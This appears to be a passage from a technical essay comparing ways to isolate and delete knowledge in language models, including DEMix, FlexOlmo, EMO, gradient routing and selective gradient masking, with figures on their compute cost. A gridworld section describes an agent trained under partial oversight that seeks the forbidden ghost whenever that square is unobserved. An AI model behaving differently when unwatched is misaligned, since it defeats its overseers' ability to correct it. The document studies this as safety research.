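| 125 million | 19.9 | 19.2 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| 350 million | 15.8 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 14.7 |
| 760 million | 14.3 | 14.3 | 14.2 | 13.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 13.6 | 13.4 | 13.8 | 13.4 |

With one expert per document, DEMix's advantage over the dense model shrinks as the models grow and becomes a slight disadvantage at the largest size, where the gap between 13.6 and 13.8 is about 0.015 in loss. If the scaling exponent is 0.05, as in the earlier illustrations, that is a compute penalty of roughly 10%, though rounding in the published figures could move it several points either way. DEMix had this penalty even though it stored 7 billion parameters and the dense model stored only 1.3 billion. The extra storage probably helped most at the small sizes, where the dense model was short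 of capacity.

The last column comes from a method that softens the separation at test time. It asks how well each expert predicted the text so far and applies Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{domain } j \mid \text{text}) \propto P(\text{text} \mid \text{domain } j)\,P(\text{domain } j),$$

then mixes the experts' outputs in those proportions. This recovers some of the benefit of sharing, but the model has to run several experts to find the weights. At 1.3 billion parameters it also does no better than a dense model that simply gets a label for the domain.

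Separation helped some domains and hurt others. In the largest models, perplexity fell from 13.5 to 12.2 on computer science papers and from 14.0 to 12.6 on reviews, but rose from 13.8 to 14.6 on general web text, from 12.5 to 13.3 on news and from 28.4 to 30.6 on Reddit. Gururangan and colleagues attribute the losses to overlap between domains, since web text has much in common with the others and so gains from shared parameters. The dense model in this comparison did not balance its training data across domains, and Reddit and news were the two largest, so it may have done better on them because it saw more of both. That can't explain the result for web text, which made up only about 9% of the corpus, less than the one-eighth share that DEMix gave it.

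Gururangan and colleagues also tested removing experts from their smallest model. Disabling a domain's expert raised the average perplexity on that domain from 18.2 to 28.5. A model retrained without the domain reached 30.6, so most of the domain's knowledge was in its expert. They warn that removing an expert does not guarantee complete forgetting, because the attention layers and embeddings were trained on all the domains.

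### How DEMix failed in later tests

Cloud and colleagues tried DEMix on children's stories, with one expert for stories that mention forests or trees and another for the rest. Deleting the forest expert removed knowledge as intended when every forest story was labelled. When some labels were missing, deleting it lowered the loss on forest stories. The general expert had trained on the unlabelled forest stories as well as the much larger set of other stories, and it predicted forest stories better than the forest expert did.

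The design makes this hard to avoid. An unlabelled forest story passes only through the general expert. The prediction doesn't depend on the forest expert's parameters, so their gradient is zero and the forest expert learns nothing from the story. If both experts were active and the network added their outputs, the forest expert could already supply part of the right answer, leaving less for the general expert to learn. Cloud and colleagues call this effect *absorption*, and it requires the forest expert to take part in the forward pass.

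The stories test by Roland and colleagues, which used networks of 26 million parameters, exposed a different weakness. Four of the 48 topics each had their own expert, and the other 44, the core topics, shared one. Even on topics whose own expert was switched on, DEMix's compute ratio was only 0.18, lower than its 0.25 on the core topics and its 0.26 on topics it was supposed to lack. Roland and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a shared core. If the topics are about equally frequent, each single-topic expert had to learn even basic grammar from only about 2% of the stories. The smallest domain in the original DEMix corpus had 700 million words, and Gururangan and colleagues had assumed that every domain would have enough data.

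This explains the 0.18 better than the 0.25. The core topics made up over 90% of the topics, and a model trained only on those stories, by filtering, reached 0.96, so something else must have held the core expert back. One possibility is that training followed the original DEMix recipe, which gives every domain an equal share. With five domains, the core would have received only a fifth of the training. I would therefore not treat 0.25 as typical of separate experts.

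### What a shared core adds

*MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) tested sharing more directly, using 32 experts, four of them active at a time, on text from eight domains. Sending every token to its own domain's experts gave the highest validation loss of the schemes compared. A fixed rule that treated half the tokens as belonging to a domain and half as general gave the lowest loss, beating even learned routers. A developer can therefore impose structure without raising the loss, as long as shared experts handle the material common to all domains.

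Gururangan and colleagues found in early experiments that performance got worse when they alternated layers of domain experts with ordinary shared layers, particularly in domains with unusual vocabulary. These results suggest a problem with sharing whole layers, where every domain has to use the same MLP. A shared expert that runs beside the domain experts avoids this, because each domain keeps its own parameters in every layer.

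### FlexOlmo: separate training around a public expert

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) built a model of this kind in *FlexOlmo* to let organisations such as hospitals contribute to a language model without handing over their data.

The starting point is an ordinary model with 7 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens of public web text. Each data owner takes a copy and adds a second MLP to every layer, initialized as a duplicate of the public one. The owner then trains the new MLPs on private data, for 50 billion tokens in these experiments, while the public MLPs and the attention layers stay frozen. Because every owner's expert is trained alongside the same frozen weights, the experts are roughly compatible with one another even though they have never been trained together. When the experts were not trained this way, the average score in a four-expert test fell from 46.7 to 38.8,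 not far above the public model's 36.9.

The merged model also needs a router, which normally requires joint training. Shi and colleagues give each expert $i$ its own list of numbers $r_i$, which starts as an average embedding of the owner's documents and then trains along with the expert. To merge the experts, they simply stack these lists. For a token with internal representation $x$, the router scores each expert by $r_i \cdot x$, and the layer's output is

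$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{top } k} \text{softmax}(r \cdot x)_i \, M_i(x),$$

where $M_i$ is expert $i$ and the sum covers the $k$ experts with the highest scores. An owner's expert has competed only with the public one in training, so its score gets a small handicap to keep it from winning too often in the merged model. An optional last step tunes the router on public texts that resemble the private ones.

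The full model had eight experts and 37 billion parameters, 20 billion of them active. Shi and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 41% over the public model across 31 tasks, but the average scores they publish rise by 24%, from 42.4 to 52.4. Much of the rise comes from mathematics (8.2 to 48.5) and code (1.1 to 17.2), while the other nine scores improve by about 6 points on average. The public model was not trained on the private data, so this comparison shows that the merged experts work but gives little information about how much keeping them separate reduced performance.

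To measure how much the restriction hurts performance, Shi and colleagues trained an unrestricted mixture of experts on the combined data, starting from the same public model. They compared the two approaches on 24 tasks, using four experts. At equal training compute, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8 and the unrestricted model averaged 46.3. However, joint training took about twice as much compute per token, so the unrestricted model was trained on only half the data. When it was trained on all the data, with twice the compute, it scored 51.5.

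FlexOlmo's lead at equal compute comes mainly from general abilities. On five tasks that require written answers, FlexOlmo scored 59.8, the public model 58.8 and the unrestricted model 53.8. The unrestricted model did better on code, scoring 22.2 to FlexOlmo's 17.3. Freezing the public expert seems to protect the model's existing abilities, while joint training lets the model learn more from some of the new data.

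If scores rise evenly with the logarithm of compute between the two unrestricted models, FlexOlmo matches a joint model with about 1.2 times FlexOlmo's compute, or 1.05 times if FlexOlmo skips the optional router tuning. These estimates are rough, and with only 100 test questions per subtask, neither is clearly different from 1. For a developer short of compute, the tax is close to zero. But owners of private data usually have a fixed amount of it, and a developer who could pool that data and had the extra compute would lose 3.7 points by keeping the experts separate.

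*Breaking the Language Model Monolith* (Shi, 2026) reports another comparison at equal training compute, in which FlexOlmo with added mathematics and code experts beats the dense model OLMo-2 7B. This comparison has the same limitation as the DEMix results, because the modular model has more parameters than the dense one.

Unlike DEMix, FlexOlmo guarantees that deleting an owner's expert removes all influence of that owner's data, because no parameter outside the expert has trained on it. The capability may survive, though. The public model already scored 76.0 at writing news, compared with 80.7 for the full FlexOlmo, so deleting the news expert can't remove the ability to write news. To isolate virology this way, a developer would also have to filter it out of the public data and deal with the labelling problems that filtering brings.

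Freezing all the shared weights may also work better in pretraining than in later stages. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) used the same method in post-training, where models learn behaviours such as writing out their reasoning, and the domain experts became significantly worse. The paper's hypothesis is that MLPs can store new knowledge well enough, but new behaviour also requires changes to attention.

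### Why learned routers do not sort by subject

Many large language models are already mixtures of experts, so it would be convenient if their routers had put virology in a few experts unprompted. Nothing in ordinary training asks them to. The router learns whatever assignment lowers the prediction loss, subject to a balancing term that keeps all the experts busy. With $n$ experts, where $f_i$ is the share of tokens sent to expert $i$ and $P_i$ is the router's average probability for it, a common form of this term is

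$$n \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i P_i .$$

The load-balancing term favours even use of the experts regardless of what they learn, as *Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models* (2026) points out. Training programs often compute the term over only a few documents at a time, which pushes the tokens of each document to spread across many experts. A developer who wants to delete a subject needs the tokens on that subject to go to only a few experts.

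In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) grouped tokens by the experts a standard model chose for them, and found groups such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles. A virology paper contains all of these, so its tokens go to many different experts. *RouterInterp* (2026) reports that the features that best predict when an expert is active come from many unrelated topics. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) concludes that, without an explicit objective, there is no reason to expect routing to follow human categories.

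Experts do specialise by subject to some extent. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, scored neurons in six models by how much they contribute when the model reads text from a given domain, such as medicine, mathematics or code. The top 6.25% of neurons overlapped by 58–74% between two samples from the same domain and by 15–24% between domains. Between two-thirds and five-sixths of the neurons important to only one domain were in the 13–23% of experts where that domain was over-represented. But those experts also serve other domains, so deleting them would damage unrelated abilities and still leave some of the neurons important to the target domain in place.

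### Pretraining for separable experts

Wang and colleagues changed the training objective so that experts would group by subject without subject labels. Their method, EMO, relies on documents usually keeping to one subject. For each document, it averages the router's probabilities over all the tokens, selects the $d$ experts with the highest averages, and routes every token only to experts in that pool. The pool size $d$ varies randomly between documents, because models trained with a fixed size did worse with other sizes. EMO computes the balancing term over many documents at once so that it doesn't work against the pools.

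Wang and colleagues trained EMO and a standard mixture of experts on the same trillion tokens. Both models had 14 billion parameters, about 1 billion of them active, and 128 experts per layer, including one that is always on. They describe the full models as matching, but EMO seems slightly worse based on the scores.

| Test | Standard, 130 billion tokens | EMO, 130 billion tokens | Standard, 1 trillion tokens | EMO, 1 trillion tokens |
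|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice sets | 60.1 | 59.1 | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five written-answer sets | 51.0 | 49.2 | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 37.5 | 38.1 | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version) | 15.8 | 15.5 | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 5.2 | 4.2 | 13.9 | 12.0 |

EMO scores below the standard model on the same four of the five tests at both lengths of training. Averaged over all five, its deficit is 0.7 points after 130 billion tokens and 1.0 after a trillion. The larger deficit is about a sixth of the 5.9 points that the standard model gained on average from nearly eight times as much data. If scores rise evenly with the logarithm of training, the standard model could have matched EMO's final average with almost 30% less compute. That estimate is too rough to rely on, since it uses only two training lengths and chance differences between runs could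 account for part of the gap. It is still a reason to measure the deficit properly.

In return, a small group of EMO's experts can work without the rest. When Wang and colleagues kept only the 32 experts per layer most relevant to a subject, accuracy on that subject fell by about 1 point for EMO and about 10 for the standard model. With 16 experts, it fell by 3 points for EMO and 15 for the standard model. Applying the document rule only in the last 50 billion tokens of training separated the experts less well, and cutting to 32 experts then lowered MMLU accuracy by 3.5 points instead of 1.4.

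The role of the always-on expert is less clear than the DEMix results suggest. In a smaller test with a fixed pool of 32, adding it raised the full model's MMLU score from 31.9 to 33.6 but slightly lowered the reduced models' scores. After fine-tuning, it made almost no difference. EMO may need an always-on expert less than DEMix does because its pools overlap, so an expert that learns something generally useful can serve many kinds of document.

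These experiments show that a model can retain a subject after most of the other experts are deleted. For safety, deleting a subject's own experts must remove that subject and leave everything else intact. Wang and colleagues suggest this use but don't test it. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tests it on existing mixture-of-experts models by adding new experts and fine-tuning the whole model on 250 million tokens to move hazardous knowledge into the new experts. Deleting these experts lowered scores on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to weapons and cyberattacks, by 11.1 to 38.9 percentage points. The paper describes the loss of general capability as mild. In one model, it also reports that deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts, with five random seeds, did not by itself remove the hazardous knowledge, so the loss of parameters alone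 cannot explain the drop.

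## Gradient routing: the first language-model experiments

Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in October 2024, avoids DEMix's weakness with missing labels. Every part of the network contributes to every prediction, and the labels determine only which parts learn from each example. The first experiments removed knowledge even when many labels were missing, but the remaining models were also worse at ordinary text.

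### The masked backward pass

Training computes gradients by working backwards from the loss. Cloud and colleagues treat the network as a graph. Each node $v$ is a value that the network computes in the forward pass, and its children are the nodes that take $v$ as a direct input. In ordinary training, the chain rule gives the effect of $v$ on the loss $L$ as a sum over its children: the effect of $v$ on each child, times the effect of that child on the loss. Gradient routing multiplies each term by a weight $\alpha$, which can differ from one training example to the next:

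$$\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_{u \,\in\, \text{children}(v)} \alpha_{(v,u)} \, \frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial u} \, \frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

The tilde marks a routed derivative. The calculation starts at the loss, whose derivative with respect to itself is 1, and runs back to the parameters. If every $\alpha$ is 1, this is ordinary training. An $\alpha$ of 0 makes training proceed as if $v$ had no effect on $u$. An $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 slows learning along that path, and a negative $\alpha$ reverses it, moving the parameters in the direction that makes the prediction worse.

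Suppose a virology passage activates both a neuron reserved for virology and a general neuron, and the mask multiplies the gradient by 1 at the virology neuron's output and by 0 at the general neuron's. Both neurons contribute to the prediction, but only the virology neuron's incoming weights change. Earlier layers also learn only through the virology neuron, even if changing what they send to the general neuron would have improved the prediction.

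In the programming library PyTorch, this takes one line per layer:

```
x = mask * act + (1 - mask) * act.detach()
```

Here `act` is the layer's output, and `detach()` returns the same values but blocks gradients. The two terms add up to `act` for any mask, so the prediction doesn't change. Only the first term passes gradients back, multiplied by the mask. The extra arithmetic is negligible compared with a transformer's matrix multiplications, so any alignment tax comes from the network fitting its data less well.

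### Expand, Route, Ablate

Cloud and colleagues used the masks to remove knowledge from language models, in a procedure they call *Expand, Route, Ablate*. They tested it most thoroughly in the setting where they had tried DEMix, with a 28-million-parameter transformer and 400,000 children's stories. The forget set was the forest stories, which made up about 20% of the data.

They added 64 neurons to the MLP in each of the first five of the network's eight layers, then trained the expanded network from scratch on all the stories. Stories in the retain set updated every parameter as usual. Labelled forest stories updated the new neurons at the full rate, but updates to the original neurons in those five layers were multiplied by a weight that depended on the token. The weight was −0.75 for "tree", which never occurs in the retain set, so the original neurons were trained to predict it less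 well. It was 1 for "the", which is common everywhere. For "bird", which is about four times as frequent in forest stories as in others, their interpolation rule gives a weight of about 0.27.

After training, the researchers deleted the new neurons and fine-tuned the rest of the model on 64 retained stories, usually for no more than two steps. The last three layers had no masks, so training on forest stories updated them normally. This probably limits how completely deleting the neurons can remove what the model learned from those stories.

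Cloud and colleagues also tried routing to attention heads instead of MLP neurons, but performance on the retain set then suffered badly after ablation.

### Removal and damage in the stories model

In the main experiment, Cloud and colleagues varied the share of forest stories that had labels, and treated unlabelled forest stories as ordinary stories in training. Expand, Route, Ablate raised the loss on forest stories by more than data filtering did whenever less than 100% of them were labelled, and more of the increase remained after the models were retrained on 64 forest stories. The loss on retained stories also rose, in proportion to the amount of data routed. When a reader asked how much the method degraded performance compared with normal training, one author answered that in this setting it "hurts performance a lot".

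With complete labels, filtering resisted retraining best and did less damage to performance on the retained stories, so there was little reason to prefer routing. Cloud and colleagues also tested RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which fine-tunes a finished model to corrupt its internal representations of the forget set. RMU initially produced the highest loss on forest stories, but retraining reversed most of the increase. After a correction for its general damage, Expand, Route, Ablate was about as robust as RMU, and combining the two methods was more robust than using either alone.

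The damage is visible in sample stories from models trained on four times as much data. The filtered model fluently continued an opening about a kind girl named Lily that had nothing to do with forests, but the routed model, after ablation, wrote that the characters found a toy "under a big, and the boy was very happy", with a noun missing where "tree" would fit.

A control network went through the same expansion, deletion and fine-tuning without any routing, and deleting its extra neurons had a negligible effect. This rules out the loss of 64 neurons per layer as the cause. Routing had made those neurons important for ordinary stories as well as forest ones.

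### Twenty virology tokens in a larger model

Cloud and colleagues then trained a 0.7-billion-parameter model on about 13 billion tokens of educational web text, plus biology papers from the forget set of WMDP, the weapons-knowledge benchmark. They chose 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", and routed them to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight of 20 layers. The rest of the text trained those neurons normally.

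After deleting the 80 neurons in each layer, they repaired the model with 32 steps of training on general text, about 4 million tokens or 0.03% of the original training. They then tried to restore the virology knowledge by training for 20 steps on two of the biology papers, and recorded the lowest loss.

| Test text | Before ablation | After ablation | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
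| General web text | 2.925 | 4.864 (+1.939) | 2.957 (+0.032) |
| Biology papers | 2.596 | 4.283 (+1.687) | 2.778 (+0.182) |
| Biology papers, without the 20 tokens | 2.567 | 4.205 (+1.638) | 2.738 (+0.171) |

Ablation alone raised the loss on general text more than the loss on biology papers, so it was not selective. A loss increase of 1.939 means the typical probability of the correct next token fell by a factor of seven. Ablation probably had this effect because general text had been training the 80 neurons all along, so they held general abilities that the other neurons relied on. Repair restored nearly all of those abilities but less of the virology knowledge.

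A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that the two kinds of retraining weren't comparable, because the repair used many different passages of general text while the attempt to restore virology repeated the same two papers. That is a much weaker intervention. The authors accepted this and retrained the model on its original mixture of data, 12 times with different samples. General loss returned almost to its starting value, but loss on biology papers stayed about 0.1 above where it had started. The difference is smaller than the table suggests, but it is still evidence of removal. The latest version of the paper by Cloud and colleagues, dated 29 November 2024, still has the original figures of 0.182 and 0.032.

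The 0.032 increase in loss is equivalent to losing about 20% of the training compute with a scaling exponent of 0.05, as in the earlier illustrations, or about 10% with an exponent of 0.1. But it may not be the whole tax, because it compares the routed model only with itself before ablation. If routing had already made the model worse during training, the starting loss of 2.925 would include that damage. Measuring that damage would require an ordinary model trained on the same data, which the experiment didn't include. It also didn't include a model trained with the papers filtered out of the data, so we can't tell whether filtering would have achieved the same result with a smaller tax.

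### Images and the L1 penalty

The cost seems to be higher when a developer tries to separate things that a network would naturally learn together. Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstruct them. They routed the digits 0–4 to one half of the 32 numbers and 5–9 to the other. A separate decoder given only the half reserved for 5–9 reconstructed those digits with an average error of 0.08, compared with 0.32 for the digits 0–4.

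This separation needed an *L1 penalty*, a term added to the loss, equal to a small constant times the sum of the absolute values of the 32 numbers. The penalty pushes each number towards zero unless it is useful. When the experimenters removed this penalty and a smaller one on correlations between the halves, routing no longer separated the digits. Filtering also failed to separate them without the penalties. A network trained only on 5–9 learned an encoding from which a decoder could reconstruct 0–4 equally well, presumably because all digits consist of similar strokes.

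The March 2025 agenda acknowledges that such a penalty may itself raise the loss. In networks without routing, adding the two penalties raised the error in reconstructing digits from one half of the encoding to 0.13, from between 0.08 and 0.09. This is only indirect evidence that the penalties raise the loss, because the error might have risen less for a decoder that used the full encoding.

A classifier for 100 kinds of object also became significantly less accurate when routing split its internal representation between two groups of 50. Quick follow-up tests suggested that routing, rather than the L1 penalty, caused the drop. In forum replies (*All of cloud's Comments + Replies*), the lead author, Alex Cloud, called such splits "highly unnatural" because networks tend to learn features that many classes of image share. Cloud did not expect larger models to change this.

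The L1 penalty can't explain the damage in the stories model, where it was so weak that networks trained with and without it had the same loss on forest stories (1.47).

### Absorption

Cloud and colleagues hypothesize that routing works with missing labels because of absorption, the effect that DEMix lacks. In their account, routed examples create features that also help to predict related, unrouted examples. This leaves less error to correct on the unrouted examples, so training doesn't build the same features elsewhere.

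The effect is easy to reproduce in a toy model. Suppose the right output for every forest story is 1, and the network outputs $a + b$, where $a$ comes from the general region and $b$ from the forest region. Both start at zero, and each update is proportional to the remaining error, $1 - a - b$. A share $q$ of the forest stories have labels and update only $b$, while the rest update both. On average, $a$ then moves $1 - q$ times as far as $b$, and training ends at

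$$a = \frac{1-q}{2-q}, \qquad b = \frac{1}{2-q}.$$

If half the stories have labels, deleting the forest region leaves the network with a third of the right answer. A filtered model trains on the unlabelled half with no forest region to learn part of the answer, so it learns the whole answer itself ($a = 1$). But the size of the advantage depends on how quickly each region learns. If the general region learns ten times as fast, perhaps because it is much larger, it ends up with five-sixths of the answer.

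The clearest sign of absorption in a real network came from a model with 303 million parameters. When the next token was "California", masks in layers 6 to 18 blocked every gradient except the one for a single entry of the residual stream, the vector passed between layers. Afterwards, the tokens most closely aligned with that entry included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", none of which had been routed. Changing the entry by a fixed amount made the model write about California and other states. The virology experiment also suggests absorption, because the loss on biology papers stayed high even when the calculation left out the 20 routed tokens.

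Some of the removal in the stories model may be due to suppression. Because "tree" had a weight of −0.75, labelled stories trained the original neurons to predict the word badly, which would also raise the loss on unlabelled forest stories. Cloud and colleagues made a preliminary check for this. Compared with a filtered model, the ablated model had a lower loss on the routed tokens and a higher loss on the other tokens in forest stories, which they took as evidence against mere suppression. But this is a weak test, since a model that has never encountered the word "tree" gives it almost no probability. A commenter asked for a comparison with methods that train a model to do worse on the forget set. Cloud and colleagues had not run one and regarded RMU as a sufficient stand-in. The concern about suppression has little force against the other two language-model experiments, where the corresponding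 weights were zero or about −0.00000005.

If absorption is real, it explains how a method with a higher tax can still be preferable to filtering. A developer who expects to miss many dangerous documents might accept somewhat worse general performance to contain what the model learns from them.

The stories experiment probably exaggerates this benefit, because its labels were missing at random. A developer with half the forest stories labelled could train a classifier on them and find most of the rest. The advantage over filtering would matter most for documents that a classifier can't recognise. The California and virology experiments are closer to that case, since their labels covered only a few words from a much wider subject, but neither included a filtered baseline.

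### A negative tax in a gridworld

Cloud and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train an agent that moves around a grid of 25 squares. The episode ends when the agent reaches either the diamond or the ghost. The developers want it to go to the diamond, but they can tell which one it reached only if that square is under oversight. The agent's input shows which squares are under oversight, so it can learn to avoid the ghost only when the ghost's square is one of them.

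The routed agent has one expert for each of the two squares and a gate that sets how much each expert contributes. Reaching either square earns the same reward. When the developers know which square the agent reached, only the expert for that square learns from the episode, and the gate learns to favour it. In other episodes, the whole network learns. After training, the developers set the gate so that only the expert for the diamond square acts.

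They compared this with filtering, which discards episodes with an unknown outcome, and with naive training, which keeps those episodes but penalises the agent only for a ghost that the developers can identify. The routed agent did about as well with 5% oversight as the other two methods did with 30%. The naively trained agent went to the ghost whenever the ghost was closer than the diamond and not under oversight. Filtering failed to teach the best behaviour below 40% oversight, however long training lasted, because the observed episodes are not a random sample of all episodes.

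The tax is negative against either of these baselines. Cloud and colleagues also tested an agent trained on a random 10% of episodes, using an idealised filter with access to every outcome. This agent needed three to four times as many training steps to match the routed agent's early performance, but its return was eventually about 0.2 higher, on a scale where reaching the diamond earns at most 1. The routed agent's remaining weakness was walking into the ghost when the ghost lay on the shortest path to the diamond. The tax is therefore positive against this baseline after enough training, but a developer with 10% oversight could not build the filtered agent.

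It is unclear how far this result would carry over to a realistic system. The developers remove the agent's tendency to seek the ghost but keep its skill at navigating. Further training cut the virology model's general loss from 4.864 to 2.957, but they can't safely use it here because it might bring the tendency back. The agent therefore has to work as soon as they switch the ghost expert off, and Cloud and colleagues warn that this won't be the case in general.

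### Objections and replies

Cloud and colleagues thought that if their research programme failed, the most likely reason would be that the tax was too high for the method to compete with ordinary training. They suggested that the tax might be high because the desired structure is unnatural for neural networks, or because gradient routing is a poor way to produce it. They had also needed careful tuning to limit the damage, and suspected that such tuning might be too expensive for larger models.

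A forum user called shash42 put the first worry more strongly in an exchange with cloud, arguing that earlier kinds of modular training had never caught on because "its always better to train a combined model". "Always" is too strong, because in the mixture-of-experts comparison described earlier, a fixed division between general and domain experts had a lower loss than learned routing. Gradient routing also allows more sharing than separate experts do, since a virology neuron can use everything the general neurons compute. But shash42 is right that some sharing is lost, because the masks prevent virology text from improving the general neurons.

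Another commenter, who considered the work valuable, doubted that techniques like gradient routing could ever bring the tax below tenfold. With a scaling exponent of 0.05, a tenfold tax would raise the loss by about 12%, from 2.925 to roughly 3.28. The repaired virology model's loss was well below that, but this comparison leaves out any damage done before ablation. In the biology experiment described earlier, the original method needed about five times a filtered model's compute, which suggests that the worry was reasonable. The same commenter expected that combining DEMix with gradient routing might do better.

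The authors replied that they had applied the method too aggressively. All their 2024 experiments masked the outputs of neurons or layers, and they expected the milder approach of masking parameter updates to do less damage. The March 2025 agenda added occasionally training the ablated model. Cloud gave a 40% chance that modest changes would make localisation much more stable and lower the tax both before and after ablation, and saw no point in scaling the method up if they did not. Cloud later co-authored the July 2026 paper by Roland and colleagues, whose removable modules are based on gradient routing.

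## Selective gradient masking: removing biology from a Wikipedia model

Shilov and colleagues tested *selective gradient masking*, the milder masking that Cloud and colleagues had expected to lower the tax. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists the work among its articles for December 2025. They used the method to remove biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia, at a compute penalty of about 5% on general knowledge. The penalty was far larger in subjects close to biology, and the model was poor at biology even before they deleted the module.

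### How each kind of text trains the network

Before training, the developer reserves some attention heads and MLP units in every layer as the module, and sorts the text into three classes. Text labelled as biology passes through the whole network but updates only the module. Text that the developer is confident is unrelated to biology passes through with the module's parameters set to zero, so the other parameters learn to predict it without the module. Unlabelled text passes through the whole network and updates all of it. After training, the developer permanently sets the module's parameters to zero.

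The unlabelled class is by far the largest in the Wikipedia experiment, and it includes whatever biology the labels missed. No rule keeps that biology out of the general parameters, so the method relies on absorption to collect most of it in the module.

A parameter can keep changing after its gradient is set to zero, because standard optimisers also use a running average of earlier gradients. Shilov and colleagues gave each group of parameters its own optimiser, a design that Roland and colleagues later adopted.

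### Masking updates instead of activations

The advantage over the original masks is easiest to see in a single MLP. It turns its input $x$ into hidden values $h = \sigma(W_1 x)$, where $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function, and then into an output $y = W_2 h$. If $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss at $y$, training computes

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_2} = \delta\,h^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = W_2^{\top}\delta,$$

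and then uses $\partial L/\partial h$ to find the gradients for $W_1$ and for the layers before it.

Cloud and colleagues masked $\partial L/\partial h$. On a biology passage, this set the entries for the general units to zero, so those units' part of $W_1$ stayed fixed, as intended. But the mask also unnecessarily distorted the gradient for earlier layers, as described above. The general units' part of $W_2$ kept changing, because its gradient $\delta h^{\top}$ does not depend on $\partial L/\partial h$, so the model still stored some biology in parameters that would survive ablation.

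On text labelled as biology, selective gradient masking computes every gradient in the ordinary way, then discards the updates to the general parameters in both $W_1$ and $W_2$. The module's parameters in early layers are therefore updated with an accurate gradient, and the labelled text changes almost nothing outside the module.

### The Wikipedia experiment

The model had 254 million parameters and trained on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Wikipedia's classifier scores each article on 64 topics, and Shilov and colleagues used the highest-scoring topic as the label. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the tokens. A random 10% of the other articles formed the class known to be free of biology, and the remaining 90% were unlabelled. The researchers added no artificial label errors, but labels for whole articles are already noisy because an article on medicine can contain a good deal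 of biology.

The module consisted of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units in each of 16 layers. That comes to about 4.2 million parameters, or 1.7% of the model.

Shilov and colleagues compared the ablated model with two models trained on filtered data. The weak filter removed only the biology articles. The strict filter also removed medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment, where most of the stray biology is likely to be. Both models trained for as many steps as the unfiltered baseline. The table gives compute penalties relative to that baseline, converted from losses averaged over three runs.

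| Test text | Selective gradient masking | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (culture, geography, history and society) | 5% | −10% | −15% |
| Adjacent sciences (medicine, chemistry, earth science) | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| Biology | 99% | 95% | 96% |

The filtered models' negative penalties on general knowledge come partly from the extra general text that replaced the removed articles. But removing 3.7% of the tokens makes room for only about 3.8% more of everything else, and the weak filter's gain was 10%. Some of the rest may come from capacity that the model no longer needed for biology, and some may be chance. With a scaling exponent of 0.05, as in the earlier illustrations, a random difference of 0.3% in loss would shift the penalty by about six points. The 5% penalty for selective gradient masking is uncertain for the same reason, and the paper reports it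 as 6% in one place.

The paper attributes that 5% or 6% to the computation needed for masking. But the figure comes from the final loss, which the extra computation doesn't affect, so it must reflect a worse fit. The missing parameters account for part of it. If the baseline's compute was well divided between size and data, a network 1.7% smaller should lose roughly 1.7% of its effective compute. Much of the remainder probably comes from the unlabelled text, which trained the module along with the rest of the network. Some general ability would then have ended up in the module and been removed with it.

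In the adjacent sciences, the weak filter's 7% is the part of the loss that comes from removing biology. The ablated model is still about 33% behind the weakly filtered one (1 − 0.62/0.93). Absorption is a likely cause. An unlabelled article on an infectious disease resembles labelled biology, so the module learns from it, and ablating the module then removes medicine as well as biology.

Shilov and colleagues interpret the same figures more favourably. Their model kept some of the medicine and chemistry that strict filtering discards, while predicting biology worse than either filtered model. At any given loss on the adjacent sciences, it also had a higher biology loss than both filtered models. This is an advantage for a developer who wants to remove as much biology as possible, but one whose main concern is preserving medicine would do better with the weak filter.

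On biology, 95% means predicting as well as an ordinary model with 5% of the baseline's compute, and 99% means predicting as well as one with 1%, a fivefold difference. The 1% is approximate because the smallest model used to fit the curve had about 1.8% of the baseline's compute. Shilov and colleagues caution that the high penalties for filtering may not hold for larger models, which learn more from each example and so might pick up dangerous knowledge from the few documents that a filter misses.

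A high average loss could also come from a few words that the model could no longer predict. Shilov and colleagues ruled this out by plotting the loss on each biology token, after correcting for words with unreasonably low probabilities, and finding that losses had risen moderately across many tokens. They also repeated the experiment with military and warfare articles as the forget set and found a similar trade-off, so the result isn't specific to biology.

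### Other masks on the same task

Shilov and colleagues compared several masking schemes on this task, each with a module of the same size. One was the original gradient routing, which needed about five times as much compute as a weakly filtered model. Another disabled the general parameters in the forward pass on biology text, so the module had to predict that text by itself. Its trade-off curve also resembled the weak filter's, and it too needed more compute than filtering to reach the same point.

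Shilov and colleagues then tried looser masks. One allowed biology text to update the second matrix of each MLP and the output matrix of each attention layer. Another masked only the first matrix of each MLP and left attention unrestricted. This mask closely resembles Memorization Sinks, a method for isolating memorised text. Both models had a lower loss on general knowledge and the adjacent sciences than the model with full masking. But they removed less biology for a given loss on retained text than full masking or either filter.

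These results fit the algebra above. The second matrix determines what each unit adds to the network's running list of numbers, so if biology text can change the general units' part of that matrix, some biology knowledge will remain after the module is removed.

### The cost with the module in place

All the penalties so far apply to the ablated model. A developer who also wants to offer the full model to trusted users, such as hospitals or biosecurity researchers, needs it to be good at biology. But the default version had an 85% compute penalty on biology even with its module in place.

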